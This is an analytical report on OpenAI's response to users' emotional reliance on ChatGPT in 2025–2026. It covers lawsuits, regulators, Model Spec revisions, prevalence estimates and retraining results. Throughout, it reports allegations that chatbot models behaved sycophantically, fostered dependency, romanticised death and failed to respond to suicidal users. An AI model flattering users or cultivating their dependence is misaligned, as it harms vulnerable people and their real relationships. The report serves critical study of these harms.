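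OpenAI set out its plan to estimate users' ages on 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee. Five days earlier, the FTC had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Political pressure almost certainly affected the timing. The letter of 25 August from 44 attorneys general is less likely to have prompted the plan, because it was mainly about sexualised conversations with children and responded to revelations about Meta.

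The commitments of 27 October are the hardest to explain. In a post that day, OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of emotional reliance, reported on a retrained default model and promised to test future models for emotional reliance before release. The FTC had asked companies how they measured and monitored harm, which may have encouraged OpenAI to publish numbers. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and eventually to report how often they refer people to crisis services, but it doesn't require them to count emotionally reliant users. The post owes more to OpenAI's research, which had produced classifiers for emotional conversations by March. The new test also fits OpenAI's promise of 2 May to let behavioural problems block a launch.

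The research can't explain why OpenAI acted between May and October 2025, because the company had known about the risk of emotional reliance since at least August 2024. The rollback and outside pressure are both plausible reasons for the timing.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its corporate restructuring. They cited the death of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut in their letter of 5 September, and wrote that OpenAI's safeguards had not worked. The restructuring went ahead on 28 October, a day after OpenAI published its estimates and new test. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that the October commitments were purely scientific.

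### Where the lawsuits and inquiries stand

On 6 November 2025, ten days after the October post, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. The families of Zane Shamblin, Joe Ceccanti, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking sued over their deaths, and Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin sued over psychological injuries. The lawyers petitioned to have the courts handle these cases together with the Raine suit. In the petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without reasonable testing or warnings, and that the model's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability fostered psychological dependency and could displace human relationships. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the petition as a partisan presentation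 by its nature.

The court granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and grouped 12 suits for joint management. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December the coordinated group had 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defect even without proof that it was careless.

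One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had made the commitments. His family allege that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If they prove this, the case would be evidence that the safeguards promised in 2025 did not protect the kind of user OpenAI had singled out for stronger protection.

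The murder-suicide in Connecticut has led to lawsuits in state and federal court. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve all the issues in the federal one.

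States have since gone from writing letters to suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company sought to build dependency. Such suits make public safety promises riskier for OpenAI, because a state can use a broken promise as evidence of deception.

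The FTC's September 2025 inquiry was a study, for which the agency can demand information without accusing a company of breaking the law. Its outcome is unclear. In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on reports by CBS and ABC. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC has not announced any finding of wrongdoing in that investigation.

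The private suits may eventually provide better evidence of what prompted each commitment. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in their petition that they expected to question at least 20 company employees under oath and obtain terabytes of records. Dated plans, budgets and internal messages could show whether OpenAI had begun work on parental controls before it learned of the Raine case, and who decided in October to test every new model for emotional reliance.

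## Defining unhealthy reliance: the taxonomy and the Model Spec revisions

OpenAI first had to decide which conversations count as emotional reliance. Its 27 October post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), lists five steps, which are to define the problem, measure it, check the definitions with outside clinicians, change the model or the product, and measure again. OpenAI keeps its definitions in taxonomies, internal guides to the features of a sensitive conversation and to the responses it does and doesn't want. It also revised the Model Spec on the day of the post. The taxonomy describes the users OpenAI worries about, whereas the Spec contains rules only for the model.

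### The taxonomy's definition

The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates "healthy engagement" from "concerning patterns of use". In the post, OpenAI gives one example of a concerning pattern, a person who shows potential signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

The example involves both attachment to ChatGPT and harm to the rest of the user's life. Someone who is very fond of ChatGPT and talks to it for three hours every evening would not fit the example if they still see friends and get to work on time.

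The harm from attachment is much harder to detect than the attachment itself. Users express affection in their messages, but judging whether it has displaced friendships requires knowing what they would otherwise be doing. A few users will mention that they skipped a birthday party to keep talking, but most won't. A person with no friends may have lost them because of ChatGPT or may have started using it because they had none, and the trial by OpenAI and MIT also left this question open.

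OpenAI seems to deal with this by accepting weaker evidence. Its sample conversation for emotional reliance begins with a user who prefers talking to AIs over real people, but nothing in the message shows that the user has lost anything as a result. The word "potential" in the definition presumably covers such cases.

Small differences in wording can change who counts as unhealthily reliant. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support. Many isolated people would meet that description without having given anything up. OpenAI's own wording is narrower, at least on paper. It may also be too narrow, because people who rely on ChatGPT for decisions but feel no affection for it would lack the "exclusive attachment" it describes, even if their well-being or obligations suffered.

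OpenAI's post summarizes the taxonomy in one sentence, and the company does not appear to have published the full version. Outsiders therefore can't tell, for example, whether a single message is enough to count as unhealthy reliance, or how OpenAI classifies a romantic story that a user has asked for. OpenAI also expects to keep refining its taxonomies and warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. If it narrowed the definition, the number of users counted as reliant would fall even if nobody's behavior changed.

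### The Model Spec before October 2025

The last major revision of the Model Spec before the sycophantic update dates from 12 February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) emphasised customisation and the freedom to use AI "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that version's headings, including "Do not encourage self-harm", which does not mention delusions or mania. The Spec also included a rule against sycophancy, which the April update broke.

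Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority that determines who can override it. From highest to lowest, the levels are now root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule within a conversation. OpenAI can change a system rule for particular products or groups of users, and a user can set aside a user-level rule by asking. The rule against sycophancy is at user level, so a user can, in principle, tell ChatGPT to flatter them.

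OpenAI introduced the root level on 12 September 2025. Before that, the top level was called "platform" and had the same authority as system messages, according to OpenAI's release notes. The September revision was mostly about agents (models that take actions such as sending emails or booking flights), but it allowed OpenAI to make the October rule on relationships harder to override. A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't switch that rule off with an instruction, and OpenAI can't switch it off with a system message.

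The September revision also added a section called "No other objectives", which bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. OpenAI later described the section in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a commitment not to optimise responses for "non-beneficial time-on-site" either. The October text lists revenue but not time on site.

A passage on the model's character came closest to addressing emotional reliance. It describes the model as "an ever-patient, always-available entity" that should be mindful of users' trust. The passage probably predates the new rules, because OpenAI expanded the guidance on personality in September and reported no changes to it in October. But it gives the model very little specific guidance, since a model could be mindful of a user's trust and still tell them every night how special they are.

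### The revision of 27 October

OpenAI (2025) added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec and extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version of 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world relationships | No section on the subject | The model may not enter a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" |
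| Ungrounded beliefs | A general rule against sycophancy | The model should affirm the user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress |
| Delusions and mania | Not named in the heading on self-harm | The model should try to "recognize potential signs of delusions or mania" and respond safely |
| Indirect signs of self-harm | A rule against encouraging self-harm | The model should respond to a credible risk even if the user has not stated any intent |

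The new section on relationships also has two narrower rules. The model may not "proactively escalate emotional closeness", for example by starting to flirt. It should also help users handle their own lives instead of making decisions for them. In the example for this second rule, a user who is no longer sure they like their partner asks whether to break up. The approved reply asks when things began to change and leaves the choice to the user, while the rejected one tells them to break up. This rule partly addresses people who depend on ChatGPT for decisions but feel no affection for it.

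OpenAI wrote that the revision made "longstanding goals more explicit". For relationships, this is only partly true, because the revision also added a new rule. OpenAI had published concerns about emotional reliance since August 2024, and in the essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* it had promised to incorporate what it learned about ChatGPT's emotional impact into the Spec. But these earlier statements did not specify how the model should behave.

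The line on ungrounded beliefs is closer to a restatement of the rule against sycophancy. A model that followed that rule would already have declined to agree that television newscasters can read a user's thoughts, one of the Spec's examples. The new line differs mainly in its authority, since users can't waive it.

The duty to look for signs of delusion or mania is more of a departure, since the model must judge the user's state of mind as well as the request. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The model should ordinarily just search for flights, but the approved reply includes none and instead suggests rest and a talk with a professional or someone close. In the newscaster example, the right reply depends on whether the user is distressed. If the user is calm, the model can gently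 ask about times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. If the user is frightened, OpenAI marks the same reply as flawed because it ignores the distress, and prefers one that suggests a clinician and gives crisis contacts.

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since then. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and otherwise made only minor edits. The revision of 18 August 2026 again addressed relationships only for teenagers, but it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which may affect the guidance on ungrounded beliefs. Judging by OpenAI's summaries, the October rules on adults' relationships have not changed in substance.

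### Three hard cases

Two examples in the Model Spec resemble the case of a lonely user who tells ChatGPT that it is their only friend, though neither uses those exact words. In the first, a user writes that they feel a little lonely tonight. The approved reply expresses sympathy, offers to talk about that or something else, and asks what would help, without mentioning friends or therapists. In the rejected reply, the model says it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy. In the second example, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends. The approved reply accepts that a short break can be fine, warns that cutting everyone off could leave the user lonelier, and suggests telling the friends how the user feels. The rejected reply agrees that people let you down and recommends what the user already has "here with me".

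So the model may be kind to this user, but it may not claim a special bond or disparage other people. It shouldn't be cold either. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI rejects a reply in which the model tells an affectionate user that being someone's favourite AI means little to a language model. In the reply OpenAI prefers, the model says the compliment "means a lot" and that it looks forward to many more conversations. This seems harmless as an answer to a passing compliment, but it would be a poor answer to someone with no other friends. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule that the model should not pretend to have feelings.

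OpenAI leaves open when and how often the model should bring up other people. Under a more general guideline, the model should briefly point out a conflict with the user's long-term goals and then respect the user's decision, without becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". For the lonely user, this would mean one gentle suggestion. But the model may not have access to what it suggested yesterday, and OpenAI cuts older text from conversations that grow too long for the model to process. The user could get the same advice every evening or go months without hearing it.

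Under the October text, the model should generally go along with an adult's request for romantic role-play. It may write a love scene that stops short of explicit detail, but it should not write erotica outside certain contexts, such as scientific or artistic ones. The rule against flirting covers only flirting that the model starts, so the Spec allows a user to ask for a flirtatious character.

Romantic feelings outside the story are also allowed. In one example, a user asks whether it is okay to be developing romantic feelings for ChatGPT. The approved answer is yes, provided the feelings don't harm the user's real relationships or make them withdraw from what matters in life. In the rejected answer, the model claims to feel the connection too and tells the user not to worry about "the others".

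Role-play is harder to judge when it goes on for months with the same character. A fictional lover's "you are the only one for me" is only dialogue in a single scene, but it has the same effect as the rejected answer if the user has come to treat the character as a partner. The Spec has no example of such a long role-play and no test for when a story has become a relationship. The user's consent doesn't resolve the problem, because the rule on relationships is a root rule. The ban on erotica is only a system rule, which OpenAI can relax for verified adults, but the limit on exclusive relationships would still apply to those conversations.

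The Spec is least helpful for housebound users, such as someone with a chronic illness who talks to ChatGPT every day, feels better for it, and has little other company. Daily use alone breaks no rule, and nothing here shows that it harms the person's relationships or interferes with their obligations, so by OpenAI's definition it looks like healthy engagement. The model should therefore keep talking to them, and under the Spec it should not wrap up a conversation before the user does. Telling them to get out more would be useless and rather insulting, and there is a guideline against patronising users.

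The model should still support the user's "connection to the wider world". For a housebound person this could mean helping them write to a cousin or find an online group for people with the same illness. Whether it should suggest these things unasked is a matter of judgement. It is harder to judge what the person would have done without ChatGPT. The chats could give them enough confidence to phone an old friend, which would be good for them, or make the evenings just bearable enough that they stop phoning anyone, which would fit the definition of unhealthy reliance. The chats could look almost identical in both cases for a long time.

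### The objection that the rules are paternalistic

A critic could fairly ask why it is OpenAI's business if an adult prefers ChatGPT to people, since nobody stops a widower from spending every evening with novels or a dog. OpenAI seems to share this instinct. It wrote in the Model Spec that it wants to "avoid being paternalistic" and therefore makes as many rules as possible easy to override. It reserves root rules for what it considers necessary across all its users, and says they mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, violations of the law and threats to the chain of command. Emotional reliance doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, yet an informed adult who wants a devoted artificial partner cannot opt out of the limits on it.

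The best reply is that the rule restricts only the model. Users may still fall in love with ChatGPT, talk to it all night and ignore its suggestions, but the model may not encourage them to give up on other people, which a novel or a dog doesn't do either. A good reason not to let users switch the protection off is that those most likely to do so are already attached. If months of flattering conversation have helped to create a person's wish for an exclusive bond, the wish is weak evidence that the bond is good for them.

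This reply works well for the ban on escalating closeness and for the examples in which the model disparages friends, but less well for the section's broadest sentence, which bars the model from any relationship that reduces a person's desire for human company. Some people who are neither ill nor manipulated decide, after careful thought, that they want less company. OpenAI could have kept the ban on manipulation at root level and made the encouragement to see other people a default that adults can turn off. That would have met most of the objection with little loss of safety, though some dependent users would certainly have turned it off.

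### The objection that they are too vague to enforce

The rules depend on words such as "undermines", "undue" and "meaningful", none of which OpenAI defines. Careful readers could disagree about whether a reply breaks the rules, and a company under commercial pressure could settle doubtful cases in its own favour.

OpenAI's own figures show that experts disagree. Clinicians rating responses as desirable or undesirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, a range that covers emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health conversations together. OpenAI calls this fair agreement, but how good it is depends on the share of responses the clinicians found undesirable, which the post doesn't give. If that share was half, two people rating at random in the same proportions would agree 50% of the time, and the clinicians' agreement was roughly 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect. If it was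 a fifth, random raters would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the clinicians' agreement was only about 9% to 28% of the way.

In OpenAI's defence, a precise rule would probably be worse. A limit of two hours a day would be easy to enforce, but it would flag a housebound user and miss someone ChatGPT is persuading to leave their marriage in 40 minutes a day. A therapist's duty not to exploit a client's dependence is also unclear in borderline cases, and therapists learn to apply it from examples. The Spec's paired examples serve the same purpose for the model, and they are clear enough to rule out the worst replies. The ratings may also understate how clear the rules are, since OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations.

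But professional rules also have an enforcer outside the practice. OpenAI wrote the Spec, interprets it and decides whether a model has followed it. It also states that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so a bad reply doesn't prove that the company has broken a promise. Outsiders can identify an obvious breach, such as a model telling a user to drop their friends. For anything subtler, they would need the taxonomy, which describes wanted and unwanted replies more fully. OpenAI might have a reason to withhold parts of its self-harm guide, since people could use them to get around the safeguards, but it is harder to think of such a reason for the emotional reliance guide.

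## Estimating how many users are emotionally attached

In its post of 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The company's studies with MIT had not produced such a rate. OpenAI also gave estimates for suicidal planning and for psychosis or mania.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
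|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

OpenAI published only the percentages. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer multiplied these by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get the numbers of people. Altman had given that total shortly before, according to Santa Clara University.

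Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because they show more than one sign. With no overlap, the three groups would make up 0.37% of users, or almost 3 million people. With as much overlap as possible, they would make up 0.15%, or 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledged the overlap but did not say how large it was. Its size would be useful to know, because someone who is both suicidal and attached to ChatGPT may not be telling anyone else about their suicidal thoughts.

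Gizmodo converted the 0.03% into 5.4 million messages a week, or 4.5 for each of the 1.2 million attached users. On the same figures, the average ChatGPT user sends about 22 messages a week. An attached user who sent that many would show attachment in about one message in five, and one who sent more would show it in a smaller share, so most of these users' messages are presumably ordinary.

### Why rare signs are hard to count

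Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are attached, the rate OpenAI estimated, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 120 users who are attached and about 100 who are not. That is about 220 people, or 0.22% of users, and only about 55% of the flags would be correct.

Unattached users outnumber attached ones by more than 600 to 1, so even a detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of unattached users would produce almost as many false alarms as correct detections.

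OpenAI described this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Precision is the fraction of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall is the fraction of unsafe conversations that the system flags. The example counts users instead of conversations, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 80%. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases, and OpenAI wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

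However, OpenAI's post did not give the precision or recall of its detectors, or say whether the estimates had been corrected for their errors. If 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged by a detector like the one above, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.02% of unattached users, the true share would be about 0.16%, or 1.3 million people. A seemingly trivial difference in accuracy would therefore more than double the estimate. Checking more conversations wouldn't help, because the detector would still make errors at the same rate.

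False positives may also make heavy users look more attached than light users, even if they aren't. For example, if a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and a single flag is enough to count someone as attached, a person who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.02% chance of being miscounted that week, while a person who sends 500 has a chance of about 0.5%.

OpenAI called its figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially, so it is probably safest to treat 0.15% as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If OpenAI's definition is sensible, the number of people who showed signs of attachment each week was more likely in the hundreds of thousands or low millions than in the tens of millions.

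### What the estimate counts

The estimate depends on a definition OpenAI hasn't published, and the estimate's wording is weaker than the company's description of unhealthy reliance. It refers to "potentially heightened" attachment and doesn't mention harm to relationships, well-being or obligations. The 1.2 million may therefore include many people who are fond of ChatGPT but not harmed by it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's 0.15% figure as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of developing, "pathological emotional dependence", which it describes in terms of craving, submission and self-deception. That condition is more severe than what OpenAI measured, so the figure doesn't show that 0.15% of users have it.

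A company or research group can publish such definitions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose autonomy in real conversations with AI models, includes its rating guide for dependence. Raters must rely on what the user writes, such as "I can't function without you", and may not automatically treat heavy use, politeness or enthusiasm as signs of a problem. The user in OpenAI's sample conversation expresses a preference for AIs but not quite a need, so a rater following this guide might well not count it as dependence. Two reasonable definitions could easily produce quite different totals from the same conversations.

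The estimate also covers only a single week. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, the share for the whole year is also 0.15%. If different people show them each week, the share reaches about 0.6% within four weeks. Presumably the group changes partly from week to week. How long the attachment lasts matters because a few intense evenings after a break-up are a smaller problem than a year of dependence.

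### Whether ChatGPT caused the attachment

Platformer asked how much chatbots trigger or worsen the conditions OpenAI had counted. Much suicidal thinking clearly occurs without them. The article cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT would receive many messages from suicidal people even if it had no effect on anyone's mood.

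Attachment is different, because people can only become attached to ChatGPT by using it. But the estimate can't show whether the model's behaviour encouraged the attachment. The MIT Media Lab summarised its joint research with OpenAI by saying that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence social and emotional outcomes, and a single percentage can't separate these two influences.

OpenAI could separate them better than anyone else by using its A/B tests, but it would need large groups. At a rate of 0.15%, a group of 100,000 users contains about 150 attached people. If a new version raised that to 180, the increase would be 20%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With a million users in each group, chance would almost never produce a 20% increase. A million people is a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI has enough users to run such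 a test.

### The missing second estimate

A day after OpenAI's post, Adler complained in a New York Times essay (also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*) that the company hadn't compared its figures with earlier ones to show whether anything had improved. He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety data. On 3 November, three former officials of federal consumer agencies objected in a piece for Georgetown Law (2025) that OpenAI had neither described its method in detail nor committed to regular updates. They also asked why it had chosen these categories and not others, such as substance abuse. Platformer hoped for new data within six months or a year.

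More than a year later, OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of attachment. The International AI Safety Report still used the October figures in February 2026. OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, published in October 2026, focused mainly on time spent, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Fewer than 2% of teenagers used it for more than three hours without a break. Long sessions may be a warning sign, but they can also result from ordinary schoolwork, such as writing an essay.

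There is only one data point for emotional attachment, although OpenAI can publish trends. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) introduced new data from Signals, the company's public series on how people use ChatGPT over time. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, used OpenAI's data to follow a change in demand for writing help over more than two years.

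In OpenAI's defence, attachment to a chatbot is harder to detect than a request for help with a cover letter. Publishing a trend distorted by changes in method could also be worse than publishing none. In the detector example above, halving the rate of false alarms would reduce the flagged share from 0.22% to 0.17% even if users had not changed. A fairly simple remedy is to run the old and new detectors on the same week's conversations and publish both results.

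OpenAI said it would keep measuring but did not commit to publishing the results, and it may have continued internally. Adler had warned in an earlier post, quoted by Santa Clara University, that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. The October estimates are a partial exception, since they led to headlines about millions of troubled users, but they appeared next to figures showing that the model had improved. A second estimate showing that attachment had risen would be harder to present as progress.

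The number of attached people could have grown even if the share didn't. ChatGPT reached 900 million users in February 2026 and a billion in July, according to a Korean news article by 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. At 0.15%, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million attached people. The share would have had to fall to 0.12% to keep the number at 1.2 million.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study from outside OpenAI, found that posts about emotional engagement on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT started becoming more common in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o. The study can't show what share of users are emotionally attached, because it also counts posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and Reddit posters aren't typical users. But the rise began almost a year before the sycophantic update of April 2025, so the update can't have started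 it.

### Why other figures are so much larger

On 29 November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with it. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report and notes that OpenAI has not published the figure.

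This figure is a hundred times the 0.15% from October 2025, but the two measure different things. Other large figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers and from *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes the Reddit research.

| What the figure measures | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a given week | OpenAI |
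| Requests for life advice | About 15% | ChatGPT conversations | Faisal |
| Requests for practical advice | 28.1% | ChatGPT requests | Rijo |
| Ever having used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Pew Research Center |
| Emotional engagement with ChatGPT | At least 30.5% | Complaints about GPT-5 on the Reddit forum | *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* |

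Someone who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a sister counts toward the life-advice figure without showing any attachment. One person can also have dozens of conversations in a week, so the share of conversations is weak evidence of the share of people. The Reddit figure is high partly because it covers only complaints, and people who miss an old model's warmth have more reason to complain about a new one than people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets.

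The Times article describes a Manhattan hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who has used ChatGPT and Claude to manage much of his dating life for months. He asks them to polish his dating profile and interpret messages, and he uploads transcripts of his dates for Claude to analyze. He relies on chatbots heavily, but he uses them to find a human partner, so OpenAI's detector would probably not count him as attached.

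People like him can get bad advice without being attached to ChatGPT. According to Faisal, OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that the chatbot could inflame users' emotions, analyse a situation before it had enough context, and give firm answers to questions that have no definite answer, such as "Will he love me again?" OpenAI told the Times that it was working with mental health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT handle difficult questions about relationships.

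## Retraining the default model in October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. In the release note, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services, but it didn't mention emotional reliance. On 27 October, in the post with its prevalence estimates, OpenAI explained that the update had also changed how the model responds to people who are attached to it. The company had promised in May to announce even subtle changes in behaviour, and it kept that promise only in part in the 3 October note.

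### How OpenAI retrained it

The taxonomy and the prevalence estimates were the first two of OpenAI's five steps. Clinicians helped with the other three, which were checking the definitions, retraining the model and measuring the results. According to OpenAI, more than 170 clinicians did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysing the models' answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, and giving general advice. OpenAI could have used the ideal responses for supervised fine-tuning, and the ratings as a reward signal or a check on automated graders, but it hasn't said how it used either. It also hasn't said how many clinicians did each job, so some may have written hundreds of responses while others only commented on a draft.

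OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score mostly shows that the model has learned them. It doesn't show that the taxonomies describe the right behaviour or that attached users are better off. None of the published figures measures what happened to users, such as whether they saw more of their friends.

The retraining also changed other behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new model with the 15 August version. The new model did better on most of the other safety tests but slightly worse on extremism. Its rate of false answers on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%. These differences are small, and OpenAI doesn't say what caused them.

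### The sample reply

OpenAI published one sample conversation about emotional reliance, in which a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model's reply begins by thanking the user and adding, "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me." This warmth is sensible, because someone who has just admitted something slightly embarrassing would probably take an immediate correction badly.

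The reply then states that the model's role is to add to the good things people give the user, "not replace them". It says real people can surprise and challenge the user, and can show care in ways that words on a screen can't. But in the same passage the model offers to be there "anytime". The reply ends by asking what makes talking to the model "feel easier or better than talking to people".

OpenAI's sample reply both sets boundaries and encourages companionship by the standard in *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025). Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite wrote 368 test prompts with the help of language models, including some in the voice of users who prefer AI to people. They count recommending human contact as keeping a boundary, and follow-up questions that prolong a conversation beyond what the user needs to know as a way of retaining the user. In a reply from an older OpenAI model,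 o3-mini, they marked "I'm really glad to hear" and "I'm here anytime" as encouraging companionship. OpenAI's sample reply has close equivalents of both phrases.

That standard is rather blunt, since a good therapist asks follow-up questions too. The closing question is useful because if the user answers that people judge them, or that they never know what to say, the model has something specific to help with. Without a question, the reply would be a short lecture, and the user might feel dismissed.

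However, the question assumes that ChatGPT is easier or better to talk to and invites the user to list the reasons. Listing ChatGPT's advantages over their friends may make the user believe in those advantages more firmly. OpenAI could have kept the conversation going by asking about other people, such as who the user last enjoyed talking to. The wording seems to undercut the aim slightly, but much depends on the model's next reply, which the sample doesn't include.

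OpenAI also has a commercial interest in questions that keep people talking. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. In March 2026, however, OpenAI updated a later default model to cut "teaser-style phrasing", such as endings that begin "If you want…", so it had evidently come to see some ways of prolonging a conversation as a fault.

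### Why the three improvement figures differ

OpenAI gave three figures for the model's improvement in handling emotional reliance. Two are reductions in undesired responses, and the third is a rise in compliant responses on a test, from 50% to 97%. In the unrounded scores, the failure rate on that test fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%.

| | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated test |
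|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in undesired responses | About 80% | 42% | About 95% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Sample | Recent ChatGPT use | 507 ratings or responses from challenging conversations | More than 1,000 challenging conversations |
| Grader | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | A language model |

The different baselines alone don't explain the gap. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance, so the comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the largest improvement, but it showed the smallest. Either the August GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in these conversations, or the difference comes from the samples and graders.

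The automated test probably overstates the new model's improvement because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and only 10 of the failures are the same. On a test made of the first model's 100 failures, the first would score 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI's test was less extreme, since the August model passed half of it. The result also depends on the version of the test, because the GPT-5.1 system card reports a score of 69% for the same August model.

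Live traffic is closer to what users experience, but OpenAI published only the relative change. An 80% reduction could mean that the share of bad replies fell from 10% to 2%, or from 0.5% to 0.1%. Using Gizmodo's figure of 5.4 million messages a week that show attachment, the first would be about 430,000 fewer bad replies and the second about 22,000.

The graders also looked for different things. The automated grader checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy, which the company had trained the model to follow. Clinicians can dislike a reply that follows the policy, for instance because it sounds impersonal. The clinicians' 42% figure is probably the best evidence of the quality of the replies, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and chose the conversations.

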